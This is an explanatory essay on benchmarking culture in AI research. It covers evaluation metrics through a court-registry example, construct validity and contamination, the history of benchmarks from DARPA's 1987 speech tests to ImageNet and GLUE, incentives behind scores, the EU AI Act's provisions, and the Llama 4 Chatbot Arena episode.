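# Benchmarking culture in AI research: general scores and evaluation in context, with law as the main example

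## Benchmarks, metrics and evaluation in context

Benchmarking culture is the set of shared habits and rewards that make scores on standard tests the main evidence of progress in artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers who build a new system run it on a published set of questions, count how many of its answers match the answer key, and compare the total with those of earlier systems. The practice is quick and inexpensive, and it lets groups that have never met compare their work. Critics object that it favours numbers anyone can compute for any field and neglects whether a system works for particular people in a particular setting.

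Law is a good field in which to examine that complaint. In *A rapid evidence review of evaluation techniques for large language models*, Kelsall, Tan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 140 studies of language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) in legal work. They argued that most of the studies paid too little attention to the institutions and professions in which people would use the systems. Judging that argument requires some vocabulary and a clear idea of what the usual scores measure.

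### What a benchmark is

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) gives a widely cited definition of a benchmark as one or more datasets combined with a metric. The combination must represent a task or a set of abilities, and a community of researchers must adopt it as a shared way to compare methods. Under this definition, a list of questions with an answer key is a test but not yet a benchmark if only its creators use it.

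The dataset consists of test items, which may be questions, documents or images. Each item usually comes with an answer that counts as correct. Researchers call these answers the ground truth, although the people who wrote or chose them may have made mistakes. The metric is the rule for turning successes and failures on individual items into one number. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by that number, and researchers call the top system "state of the art".

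*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, uses GSM8K to show how the parts of a benchmark fit together. Its makers want to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is answering grade-school math word problems, and the metric is exact match, which gives credit only when the model's answer is identical to the stored one. Of the 445 benchmarks, 81.3% used exact match for at least some items.

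Exact match suits an arithmetic problem with one right answer. For longer texts, researchers often use overlap metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words or phrases that an output shares with a reference text. But two sound summaries of the same court judgment may share few words or phrases.

### One hundred case files

A court registry, the office that checks papers before a judge sees them, might consider using a system that flags defective filings, such as those with a missing signature or an unpaid fee. India's government press office, the Press Information Bureau, reports that the registry of the country's Supreme Court has built tools of this kind with the engineering institute IIT Madras. The government told the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (2025), that 200 advocates had received a prototype to try and that the court used no AI tools in deciding cases.

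The numbers here are invented. The registry tests its system on 100 old files, 10 of which its staff consider defective. The system flags 12 files, and 8 of those are defective. It has therefore missed 2 defects and wrongly flagged 4 sound files, and it has correctly let 86 sound files through. Four standard metrics follow from these counts:

- Precision is the share of flagged files that are defective: 8/12, or 0.67.
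- Recall is the share of defective files that the system flags: 8/10, or 0.80.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.73.
- Accuracy is the share of all files that the system sorts correctly: (8 + 86)/100, or 94%.

Precision matters most to the clerks who check the flags, because a third of the flags are wrong and waste their time. Recall matters to everyone who handles the files later, because the system misses one defect in five. F1 combines precision and recall because either one alone is easy to inflate. A system that flagged all 100 files would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.10. The ordinary average of the two would be 0.55, which looks respectable, but F1 would be 0.18.

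Accuracy is the most familiar of the four and the least useful here. Because 90 of the 100 files are sound, a system that never flags anything scores 90% without finding a single defect. A registrar who saw only the two accuracy figures, 94% and 90%, would have little idea that one system catches most of the defects and the other none. Accuracy can mislead in this way whenever the thing sought is rare.

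Two more hypothetical systems show what F1 conceals in its turn.

| System | Defects caught | Defects missed | Sound files flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 12 files | 8 | 2 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 94% |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 10 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Flags 9 files | 7 | 3 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 95% |
| Flags 17 files | 10 | 0 | 7 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 93% |

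The last two systems tie on F1, although one misses three defects and the other, which flags 17 files, misses none but raises seven false alarms. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight. The more general F-measure has a weight, β, that the evaluator can set. With β = 2, which favours recall, the system that misses no defects scores 0.88 and the other 0.71. The formula doesn't determine β, so choosing it requires knowing whether missed defects or false alarms do more harm in this registry.

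All of these figures also depend on the staff having correctly identified the ten defective files. Lawyers faced this problem well before language models, in e-discovery, the search of electronic records for documents that the other side in a lawsuit has requested. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery*, define recall and precision for that work, and in their subtitle they raise the question of whether inconsistent assessments come from difference of opinion or human error. If a second officer in the registry decided that one of the four "sound" files flagged by the first system was defective after all, precision would rise to 0.75 and F1 to 0.78 without any change to the system.

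Ten defects is also a very small sample. The exact 95% confidence interval for a recall of 8 out of 10 is about 0.44 to 0.97, so recall on the next batch of files could be quite different. In its report AI 800-3, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general, which is what matters to a court.

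However many files a court tested, the four metrics would not show some things it would want to know. They don't show which defects the system missed, because a missing page number and a claim filed after the legal deadline each count as one. They also don't show who is affected by an error. A law firm can answer a mistaken flag the same afternoon, while a person without a lawyer may not understand the notice and may lose the case by default. DAKSH's *the silent gatekeeper*, an essay on this back-office stage of Indian courts, warns that technical shortcomings there can hinder access to justice and that the stage receives very little scrutiny. The metrics also leave out the time clerks spend checking flags. A clerk might need a minute to confirm a flag that comes with a reason, but without one the clerk has to reread the file, which may cancel out the promised saving.

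### What a score is evidence of

The registry test measures something close to what the registry needs. Many benchmarks are meant to measure something more abstract, such as reasoning or safety, and may not measure it at all. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. As Bean and colleagues explain, the idea comes from psychological testing, where nobody can check a personality score against the personality itself.

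The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* treats validity as a property of how people interpret scores, rather than of the test alone. This is a useful correction to the habit of calling benchmarks themselves valid or invalid. The registry's 94% is a good report of how the system did on 100 files, but it is almost no evidence that the system understands court procedure.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tried to examine construct validity by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped by the concept each was supposed to measure. If the labels are right, tests of the same concept should rank the models similarly, and tests of different concepts should agree less. Rankings on safety benchmarks with the same label often correlated weakly. Capability benchmarks often did not separate the concepts they were labelled with, and "reasoning" and "knowledge" tests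 agreed with each other about as well as with tests of the same label.

The BBQ benchmark is meant to reveal bias by asking questions about people from different social groups, but model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to those from the reasoning benchmarks than to those from the other bias benchmarks. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for a new commercial model, so a buyer who takes it as evidence of fairness may be looking at a reasoning score.

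Desai and colleagues point out that low agreement does not prove that a test is bad, because two authors may have meant different and equally defensible things by "safety". High agreement is ambiguous too, because stronger models tend to do better at most things, which alone would make tests of distinct abilities rank them alike. The BBQ result is harder to explain away, since it compares how closely one test agrees with its own group and with another.

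Contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, is a different threat. A model trained on the questions can reproduce the answers from memory, which raises its score without improving its ability. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, describe a subtler version in which developers choose training examples that closely resemble the test, with much the same effect. The obvious defence is to keep the questions secret, and NIST began a testing programme on that principle in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Secrecy helps only against memorisation, and a secret test can still measure the wrong thing.

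### From the test to the place of work

Even a clean and valid test covers only part of a job. Kelsall and colleagues distinguish a use case, a real-world activity such as giving legal advice, from a task, the narrower operation researchers test a model on, such as picking a label. In their example of predicting court judgments, sorting cases into guilty and not guilty is one task, but a usable system would also have to give reasons that follow legal procedure. In the registry, the task is flagging defects, but the use case also includes telling litigants what is wrong in words they understand and deciding how long they get to correct it.

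A technical system may fail to provide what people need in a setting for deeper reasons than a badly chosen task. Ackerman (2000) called this gap the social-technical gap in *The Intellectual Challenge of CSCW*, though later writers mostly say "socio-technical". CSCW, or computer-supported cooperative work, is the study of software that people use together. Ackerman's main example was P3P, a planned web standard under which a browser would compare each site's privacy practices with the user's stored preferences and, in the original plan, automatically hand over personal data when they matched.

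People make such decisions all day without effort. A professor who normally keeps a home telephone number from students might give it to one honours student who needs a consultation. Software of the time needed the categories and exceptions spelled out in advance, but people rarely know their own rules that explicitly. Ackerman held that many designers understood the social side well, but nobody knew how to build a system that fully supported it. The best available course was to build approximations and be open about what they left out.

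Language models handle loosely worded requests far better than anything available in 2000, so some of Ackerman's examples have aged. The definition has aged less because it concerns the fit between a system and its surroundings, and a more fluent system can still fit badly. Liao and Xiao (2023), in *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap*, applied it to model evaluation. They imagine a program that summarises someone's emails and chats to help them write the next message. A standard benchmark would compare its summaries with reference texts, perhaps written by annotators told to be short and extract the important information. A summary might match the reference closely without helping the user work out what to reply.

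Liao and Xiao draw on the social scientist Joseph McGrath's notion of realism in research, which is how closely the setting of a study resembles the setting its findings should apply to. They distinguish realism about context, meaning the work people do with a system, from realism about human requirements, meaning the qualities people need from it. Field studies of people at work are the most realistic in both respects, automatic scores are generally the least, and ratings by human judges fall in between. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the 445 benchmarks they examined used complete real-world tasks.

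Realistic evaluation takes money and time, and it can be less precise because a researcher in a working registry cannot hold everything else constant. Findings from one courthouse may not apply to another. Liao and Xiao accept cheap tests for early academic work on a new algorithm, but think it irresponsible for an organisation to rely on them alone when it releases a system widely. Draft guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, is compatible with this view. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* states that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective, but may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

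### Two distinctions that the debate runs together

Kelsall and colleagues describe a research culture that puts generalised metrics ahead of "context-sensitive, qualitative assessments". The phrase combines two properties, and an evaluation can have either without the other. An evaluation is context-sensitive if it is specific to a context, rather than applied in the same way whatever the field or user. It is qualitative if it results in reasoned judgement or description rather than a number.

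The F1 score of 0.73 is general and quantitative. An evaluator would compute it the same way for spam filters or tumour scans, which is misleading because tasks differ in how much accuracy they need. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who points out that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, but anyone sorting edible mushrooms from poisonous ones might want 99%.

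But numbers can also be specific to a context, to varying degrees. The registry could record the minutes of staff time per filing, or the share of mistaken flags that affect people without lawyers. In 2024, Liu and colleagues published the Legal Text Score, a metric for summaries of legal texts that gives extra weight to key legal terms and allows paraphrase elsewhere. Kelsall and colleagues welcome it but note that it may still be too general, since a summary full of correct terminology can serve a lawyer well but a layperson badly.

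Expert opinion can ignore context altogether. If a law professor calls a machine-written summary fluent and well organised without knowing who will use it, the assessment is qualitative but still general. Liao and Xiao make the same complaint about human raters who answer stock questions such as whether a text is fluent. Replacing a metric with a professor's opinion does not give an evaluation the context it lacks, but a better-chosen metric might.

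In a 2024 qualitative study, Cheong and colleagues gave small groups of legal experts realistic questions that laypeople might ask, taken from online forums and legal practices. The groups discussed how a chatbot should respond, from refusing to answer to giving detailed advice. They identified 25 factors that affect which response is right, including who is asking and the likely social consequences. No accuracy score would have produced that list, but because the participants were experts, it reflects what lawyers think laypeople need.

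## The historical record: how benchmarks came to direct AI research

For its first thirty years, AI research had no agreed way to tell a good system from a bad one. DARPA, the US defence research agency, paid for much of the work, and J. C. R. Licklider, who ran its early computing programmes, held to the motto "Fund people, not projects!" Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, draw on 45 interviews, archives and a count of about 90,000 papers to tell this history. In their account, grants of two to three million dollars a year went to a few well-known researchers at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, with few conditions. Some of the officials in charge lacked the expertise to judge the results and, according to a history DARPA commissioned, relied on a speaker's "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness".

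Researchers tested their ideas on toy problems, such as moving blocks in a simulated world, and success there rarely carried over to larger problems. In the 1980s companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs that reasoned from rules typed in by hand. When these systems disappointed, the field entered an "AI winter", in which money and jobs disappeared.

Speech recognition had its own winter much earlier. In 1969 John Pierce, a senior executive at Bell Labs, wrote to an acoustics journal that speech researchers behaved like "mad inventors". He complained that their elaborate systems taught nobody anything: "The work has been an experience, not an experiment." Liberman (2010), in the obituary *Fred Jelinek*, blames this letter and an earlier report on machine translation for halting most American research in both fields. Jelinek led a group at IBM that found an answer to Pierce's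 criticism. They kept the training and test material fixed, chose an automatic score in advance, and compared algorithms by that score.

### The speech tests of 1987

Accounts differ on who brought the idea to DARPA. Koch and Peterson credit Allen Sears, a programme manager who proposed a competition in 1985, when the budget for speech was small. Liberman credits Charles Wayne, who started a new speech programme at the agency in 1986, and traces the idea back to IBM. The accounts are not independent, since Liberman was one of Koch and Peterson's sources on the field's history. They agree on how the tests worked.

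DARPA first needed shared data. In 1988, Price, Fisher and Bernstein described the resulting collection of more than 21,000 recordings of 160 people reading sentences aloud, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. The sentences suited the naval task of managing ships and supplies through a computer database. The designers set aside some speakers and sentences for training and others for testing, so that a system could not succeed by memorising the training recordings. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes the files, dates the first two tests to March and October 1987. At the March meeting, the contractor BBN reported results on 100 sentences, 25 from each of four speakers.

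A program then compared each system's transcript with the correct one. The usual score for this is the word error rate:

word error rate = (words substituted + words left out + words added) / words in the correct transcript

Suppose the speaker reads "show all ships in port" and the system writes "show a ships in the port". It has substituted one word and added another, so its error rate is 2/5, or 40%. The score is crude because writing "a" for "all" counts the same as writing the wrong ship's name. The registry's F1 likewise counts a missing page number the same as a missed legal deadline.

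The first contest had two entrants. Carnegie Mellon's system relied on rules, while BBN's used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that uses recorded examples to estimate which words most probably produced a given stretch of sound. One of BBN's scientists recalled that linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". The statistical system won narrowly in 1987 and decisively the following year, when DARPA invited five more teams.

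### Why the method worked

Word error rates settled a decades-long debate about whether a machine needed explicit knowledge of language to recognise speech. Each side had its own idea of a good theory, but both had to accept the same result because the score counts a system's errors regardless of how the system works. Once the recordings and correct transcripts existed, scoring another system also took almost no extra work.

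The shared data also let outsiders take part. A team no longer had to record its own speakers or have contacts at DARPA, and some groups found the contests useful enough to join without funding. Pallett (1989), in *Benchmark tests for DARPA resource management database performance evaluations*, expected the naval recordings to reach a wider community soon. Three years later, the Linguistic Data Consortium was founded because a shortage of shareable data was holding research back, as Cieri, Liberman and colleagues (2022) recall in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing*.

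A fixed test also showed gains too small to see in a demonstration, such as half a percentage point. DARPA required competitors to share their methods, so others could build on these gains. Many researchers complained at first that the constant testing felt like a return to kindergarten, but people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing their own systems every hour. Liberman argues that many small improvements, without any major breakthrough, had made speech recognition and machine translation workable in many applications by 2010.

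Officials got a curve of falling error rates to show their superiors, which helped sustain funding for decades before the technology had a large market. Liberman took part in these events and admired the people who led them, and he doesn't try to separate the effect of the tests from that of the faster computers of the same years. But the testimony about how the tests changed daily work is specific and plausible.

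The early tests were also designed for a particular user, DARPA, which funded research and wanted to know which approach to a chosen task deserved the next grant.

### ImageNet and GLUE

The format soon spread beyond the agency. Researchers at Bell Labs released MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, for anyone working on vision. Conferences began to hold their own contests, and companies sponsored some of them. Koch and Peterson found that beating the best previous score became, over time, necessary, though not sufficient, for publishing at the main machine learning venues. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes the same change in the role of benchmarks, from a tool for funding decisions to the dominant method of evaluating models. It calls the new requirement the "iron rule" of machine learning, a term it takes from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt.

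The rule became famous through ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs that was far larger than anything academic researchers had used before. In its yearly contest, systems sorted pictures into 1,000 categories. The main score was top-5 error, the share of test pictures for which the correct label was not among the system's five best guesses. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, had a top-5 error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

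The gap of nearly eleven percentage points was hard to dispute, and it favoured an approach that had gone out of fashion. AlexNet's design was close to that of LeNet, a network from 1989, but it was much larger. Training on graphics cards let its builders use 60 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, compared with about 10,000 in LeNet. Research on neural networks began to grow rapidly the next year.

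Language research got a comparable standard in 2018 with GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation. It combined nine existing English tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is favourable and whether one sentence follows from another, and averaged the results into one score. Systems passed the estimated human score in little more than a year. A harder successor, SuperGLUE, came out in 2019, and systems passed its estimated human score in early 2021. By then researchers had MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, including law.

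GLUE kept the form of the DARPA tests but changed the purpose of the score. The naval contest measured how well a system transcribed a certain kind of sentence. The average of a grammar test and a film-review test has little use in itself, so the GLUE score mattered only as a sign of general language understanding. That is a much larger claim than transcription accuracy, and the contest format does nothing to support it. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024), a history of the practice, argues that benchmark datasets are often constructed arbitrarily and fall short of the breadth of the tasks they are supposed to measure.

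### Few datasets, many of them borrowed

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues measured how researchers choose their datasets. They used the June 2021 version of Papers With Code, a public catalogue that Facebook researchers created and volunteers helped to fill. For their first analysis, they kept 133 research tasks, such as face recognition and machine translation, with 26,691 papers and 2,063 datasets. They counted 49,008 dataset uses, since a paper that used two datasets counted twice.

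Their measure of concentration was the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. It compares every dataset with every other:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of times dataset i was used, n is the number of datasets in the task and x̄ is their average usage. Koch and colleagues multiplied the result by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. A value of 0 means researchers use all the datasets equally, and 1 means they use only one. In an invented example, a task whose five datasets were used 60, 15, 15, 5 and 5 times has a corrected Gini of 0.60.

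That was also the median for real tasks in 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. Concentration grew more slowly in language research, and whether it grew at all depended on the statistical model.

They then asked where the datasets came from. The table gives the median research community in each group.

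| Group of tasks | Dataset use that relied on other tasks' datasets | Datasets created for the task itself |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| General methods | 74.1% | 52.6% |
| Language | 27.4% | 76.0% |

The two columns show that in a typical community, most datasets were made for its own task, but most usage went to datasets made for other tasks. In image generation, only 7.49% of papers evaluated their systems on datasets developed for that purpose. Koch and colleagues suggest this happens partly because a result on a famous dataset earns credibility, even where a more specific dataset would be technically more appropriate.

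The famous datasets also came from a small number of institutions. In a separate analysis of 43,140 dataset usages, more than half were of datasets from twelve institutions, most of them Western.

These findings support part of the complaint about general benchmarks, because researchers did prefer the recognised test to the specific one. They do not show that this preference did harm. Koch and colleagues point out that a community has to concentrate to some extent on the same datasets to compare results, and that only rich institutions can afford certain kinds of data. The borrowing is also hard to interpret, because some researchers add new labels to an old dataset to fit it to their task while others use it unchanged, and the catalogue doesn't distinguish the two. The figures for face recognition are more worrying, because police forces use the technology. Much of that research relied on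 a few datasets, and two of the eight most used had since been retracted, one of them over serious ethical violations.

### Did benchmarking narrow the methods?

Koch and Peterson make the bolder claim that benchmarking helped to turn AI into a "monoculture" devoted to ever-larger neural networks. Their main quantitative evidence is a count of papers from 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018, sorted by keywords for five approaches. The number of papers on neural networks rose sharply in 2013. The numbers for the other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank.

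They explain the shift partly by career incentives. If publication depends on beating the best score, the safest plan is to improve the current best system slightly. A researcher with a new idea may need years to match that system and has little to publish in the meantime. Other values also received less attention. Machine learning papers once commonly included learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples and so show which methods need little data. Tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced them. In a later version of the work, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, they add that benchmarks favoured large networks, which in turn made the field more dependent on benchmarks because such opaque systems are difficult to judge any other way.

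Benchmarking was not enough on its own to narrow the field. Benchmarks dominated for some 25 years before 2012, and through most of that time decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks all flourished. They were about equally accurate, so no contest could eliminate any of them. The field narrowed only when one method began to win by a wide margin, with help from graphics cards, huge datasets and the budgets of Google and Facebook. Benchmarking probably sped up this narrowing, but it had also had the opposite effect twice, in 1987 and 2012, when a score forced researchers to take seriously a method that many experts had written off.

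Researchers disagree about whether the trade was a good one. In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht, accepting an award for older work, compared deep learning to alchemy because nobody could explain why it worked. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that avoiding methods that work just because theory can't yet explain them is like looking for lost keys under the street light. Both sides can cite protein structure prediction. Biologists had long held a contest in it with clear metrics, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold effectively solved the problem, but Koch and Peterson note that this brought biologists no closer to understanding how proteins fold.

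Interviews and publication counts are good evidence of what happened and in what order, but they can't show whether AI would have done better under another system of evaluation. No second field had the same chips, data and money but judged its work by theory and peer review. AI before 1987 is the nearest comparison, but a poor one, because its computers were too weak to test most of its theories fairly. Koch and Peterson themselves call the question of whether monocultures are better or worse at producing knowledge "unanswerable".

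### "The mistake that made machine learning"

Hardt, who works at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, asks a different question, which is why benchmarks drove progress when, by the standards of statistics, they should have failed. In the institute's essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, which shares its title with his book, he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Hardt (2025) accepts all the familiar objections he lists, including that competition encourages gaming and that results transfer badly to the real world.

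If researchers fix k models before seeing any scores and test them on n randomly drawn items, statistical theory guarantees that, with probability 1 − δ, every measured accuracy lies within √(ln(2k/δ)/(2n)) of the true one. CIFAR-10, a popular set of tiny pictures, has 10,000 test items. The 95% margin is about 1.4 percentage points for a single model and about 2.6 for 15,000 models, so heavy use alone adds little error.

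Researchers ignored the condition. For years, they looked at the scores, adjusted their models and tested again on the same public items. Someone who makes random changes and keeps whichever ones raise the score will climb the leaderboard without improving anything, and the formula does not protect against that. The early DARPA contests came closer to the theory because they used recordings that the competitors had not heard. CIFAR-10's test items, by contrast, are public, and more than 15,000 papers report results on them.

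Hardt answers that model rankings largely held up on new data, even where the accuracy figures did not. He describes the fact that benchmarks worked as "more of a hindsight observation than a scientific lesson". Even that may be generous, since the progress made while researchers used benchmarks was not necessarily caused by them.

According to Koch and Peterson, DARPA adopted benchmarks in response to an AI winter that was already under way. Liberman likewise describes the tests as the way speech research won its funding back, and government money for that work then flowed almost without a break for three decades. The journalist John Pavlus gets this history wrong in his introduction to an interview with Hardt, Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He writes that DARPA's first benchmark, in 1987, exposed the weakness of the leading AI systems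 and so helped to bring on an AI winter, with 25 years of waning interest and funding. Hardt's essay does not blame the tests for a winter. It places the first benchmarks in the late 1950s and their rise to popularity in the late 1980s. Historians have written little about machine learning before the 1980s, as Mendon-Plasek (2023) points out in *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*.

Hardt thinks language models have weakened the old arrangement. Developers now train on much of the internet, so nobody outside a company can tell how far training has prepared a model for a particular test. The tests have also multiplied. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the benchmarks that 11 major developers highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. They found 231 benchmarks, 63.2% of which appeared in only one developer's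 releases. Company announcements are a different kind of document from research papers, so this finding does not directly reverse the concentration that Koch and colleagues measured. But a buyer cannot compare two models on a test that only one of the companies reports, and comparison was DARPA's original purpose for benchmarks.

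## Incentives and incidents: why scores keep their authority

Researchers have documented the faults of benchmarks for years, and many people who rely on the scores know about them. But criticism of a particular benchmark seems to do little to reduce its popularity. Baack and colleagues give the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that peer-reviewed papers contradicted the answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the exam in model announcements came after the report. Companies clearly did not abandon the exam, but the figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because about half the year remained and the exam was new in 2025.

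### Researchers

Researchers use benchmarks partly because they are cheap. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that developers can run them repeatedly while building a model to see whether it is improving. A good score also helps a paper get published. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States, of whom eight worked in research, eight in product and three in policy. One team leader told them that a paper that "doesn't beat the benchmark" won't get published. A doctoral student described the academic goal as "to just push the number higher", but also said the job would be impossible without benchmarks, because with a benchmark everyone knows they are measuring the same thing.

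That shared knowledge is valuable. Orr and Kang describe a method for reading handwritten characters whose inventors reported 78.4% accuracy around 1960. When other researchers repeated it on shared data, it was 19.6% accurate. However, researchers get less credit for repairing a flawed test than for beating it. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) criticizes AI researchers for valuing work on data less than the more glamorous work on theory and models.

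Orr and Kang argue more broadly that machine learning has become a sport. A shared dataset works like the lines on a basketball court, which make a win in Toronto comparable to a win in New Orleans. The danger is that winning replaces the purpose of the game, and their main example is the Netflix Prize. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered $1 million for a program that predicted customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own. It released 100 million ratings and kept others back to test the entries. More than 50,000 people took part. The winning team reached the target in 2009 by combining 104 algorithms, but Netflix never used the result because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. By then the company was also streaming films, so it could see what people watched and had less need to predict how they would rate a DVD.

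The contest measured accuracy properly, and Netflix used two algorithms from an earlier stage of it. The leaderboard left out the cost of running the winner and the change in the business. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, agree that traditional benchmarks are inadequate for generative AI, but they see well-run competitions as the remedy. Several of them worked at Kaggle, which hosts such competitions. Netflix's hidden ratings support their case on rigour but don't answer Orr and Kang's objection, because a fair contest can still reward something its sponsor cannot use.

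### Companies

Companies also use scores as advertising. When Google launched its Gemini models, it reported results on more than 50 benchmarks and claimed the best result on 30 of them. Orr and Kang argue that companies use such figures to generate "hype, interest, and investment", but they don't measure how much investment a good score brings, so that part of their argument is plausible but not demonstrated.

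There is better evidence on how companies present scores. Baack and colleagues compared what the makers of each benchmark intended to measure with how AI companies described it. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it described it that way. DeepSeek and Mistral sometimes called it a test of reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Companies had also created, wholly or partly, 36 of the 231 benchmarks on which they reported their own models' scores, and OpenAI alone had created ten. Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks serve as "narrative devices" that companies use to tell a story about their progress.

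None of the 231 benchmarks tested for bias or safety problems. However, the study left out model cards, the technical documents that accompany a release, where companies usually put such results. The finding therefore covers only what companies choose to advertise, and they may well test for more.

### Buyers and journalists

People who choose or build products trust scores less than researchers do. Hardy and colleagues found that they could reject a model over a bad score but rarely accepted one on a good score alone. One research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" to a project, but a software developer had never seen anyone "launch or not launch" a product because of a benchmark. A senior engineer compared a score to body weight, which is useful for following one person from week to week but not for judging which of two people is healthier. The chief technology officer of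 another company had found no benchmark for the data its customers cared about, so its staff checked outputs by hand.

The sample is small and was recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts and social media, and most of the product staff in it were engineers rather than purchasers. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which external benchmarks had become a routine part of choosing a model. The two findings are compatible, because a buyer facing dozens of models can use scores to rule most of them out with little effort, even if the final choice depends on a trial.

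A score gives journalists a simple story, such as the 2023 Forbes headline that GPT-4 beat 90% of lawyers trying to pass the bar. The evidence about journalists is thinner and less consistent. Baack and colleagues cite one analysis that found news coverage often took the industry's claims at face value. They also cite a study of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil that found less hype, though the newspapers treated AI's impact as inevitable. Both concern AI coverage in general, so they don't show how much benchmark scores shape what reporters write.

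### What the EU AI Act requires

Regulators need a way to judge whether a system is good enough, and benchmarks are an obvious candidate. Article 15(1) of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems, which include some tools for courts, to have "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The article mentions benchmarks only in its second paragraph, which requires the European Commission, not companies, to "encourage, as appropriate, the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies". Branford and Kraft therefore overstate the law when they write that it requires benchmarking of these qualities in high-risk systems.

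Article 15 of the Act requires companies to declare a system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use. It does not specify a benchmark or a minimum score, so a company could presumably rely on a trial in a working court instead. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, these duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

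Benchmarks have a firmer place in the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act (ai-act-law.eu), a model enters the stricter "systemic risk" class if it has high-impact capabilities, which regulators judge with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". But the law also presumes these capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so a model can enter the class without anyone consulting a benchmark.

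The Commission can also place a model in the class by its own decision, using the criteria in Annex XIII. The first four criteria listed in Prighter's *Annex XIII* are the number of parameters, the training data, the computing power used in training, and the kinds of input and output. Point (e) is "the benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities of the model", and the last two points concern how many businesses and people use it. Benchmark results are part of one criterion among seven, and the Annex does not require any particular test.

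Under the explanatory text in the European Commission's *Recital 111*, any benchmark used in this way should strongly predict a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. One proposal for meeting this standard, in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies*, is to apply principal components analysis to existing benchmarks. This statistical method finds the combination of scores that best captures the differences between models. If the Commission adopted something like this, scores would gain legal weight that the Act does not give to any particular benchmark.

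### Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The operators convert the votes into a rating for each model. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a high Arena rating for one of them, Maverick. The rating belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. The operators said Meta should have made this clearer. They then added the downloadable version, which ranked far lower. Branford and Kraft quote a later interview with Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who said that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

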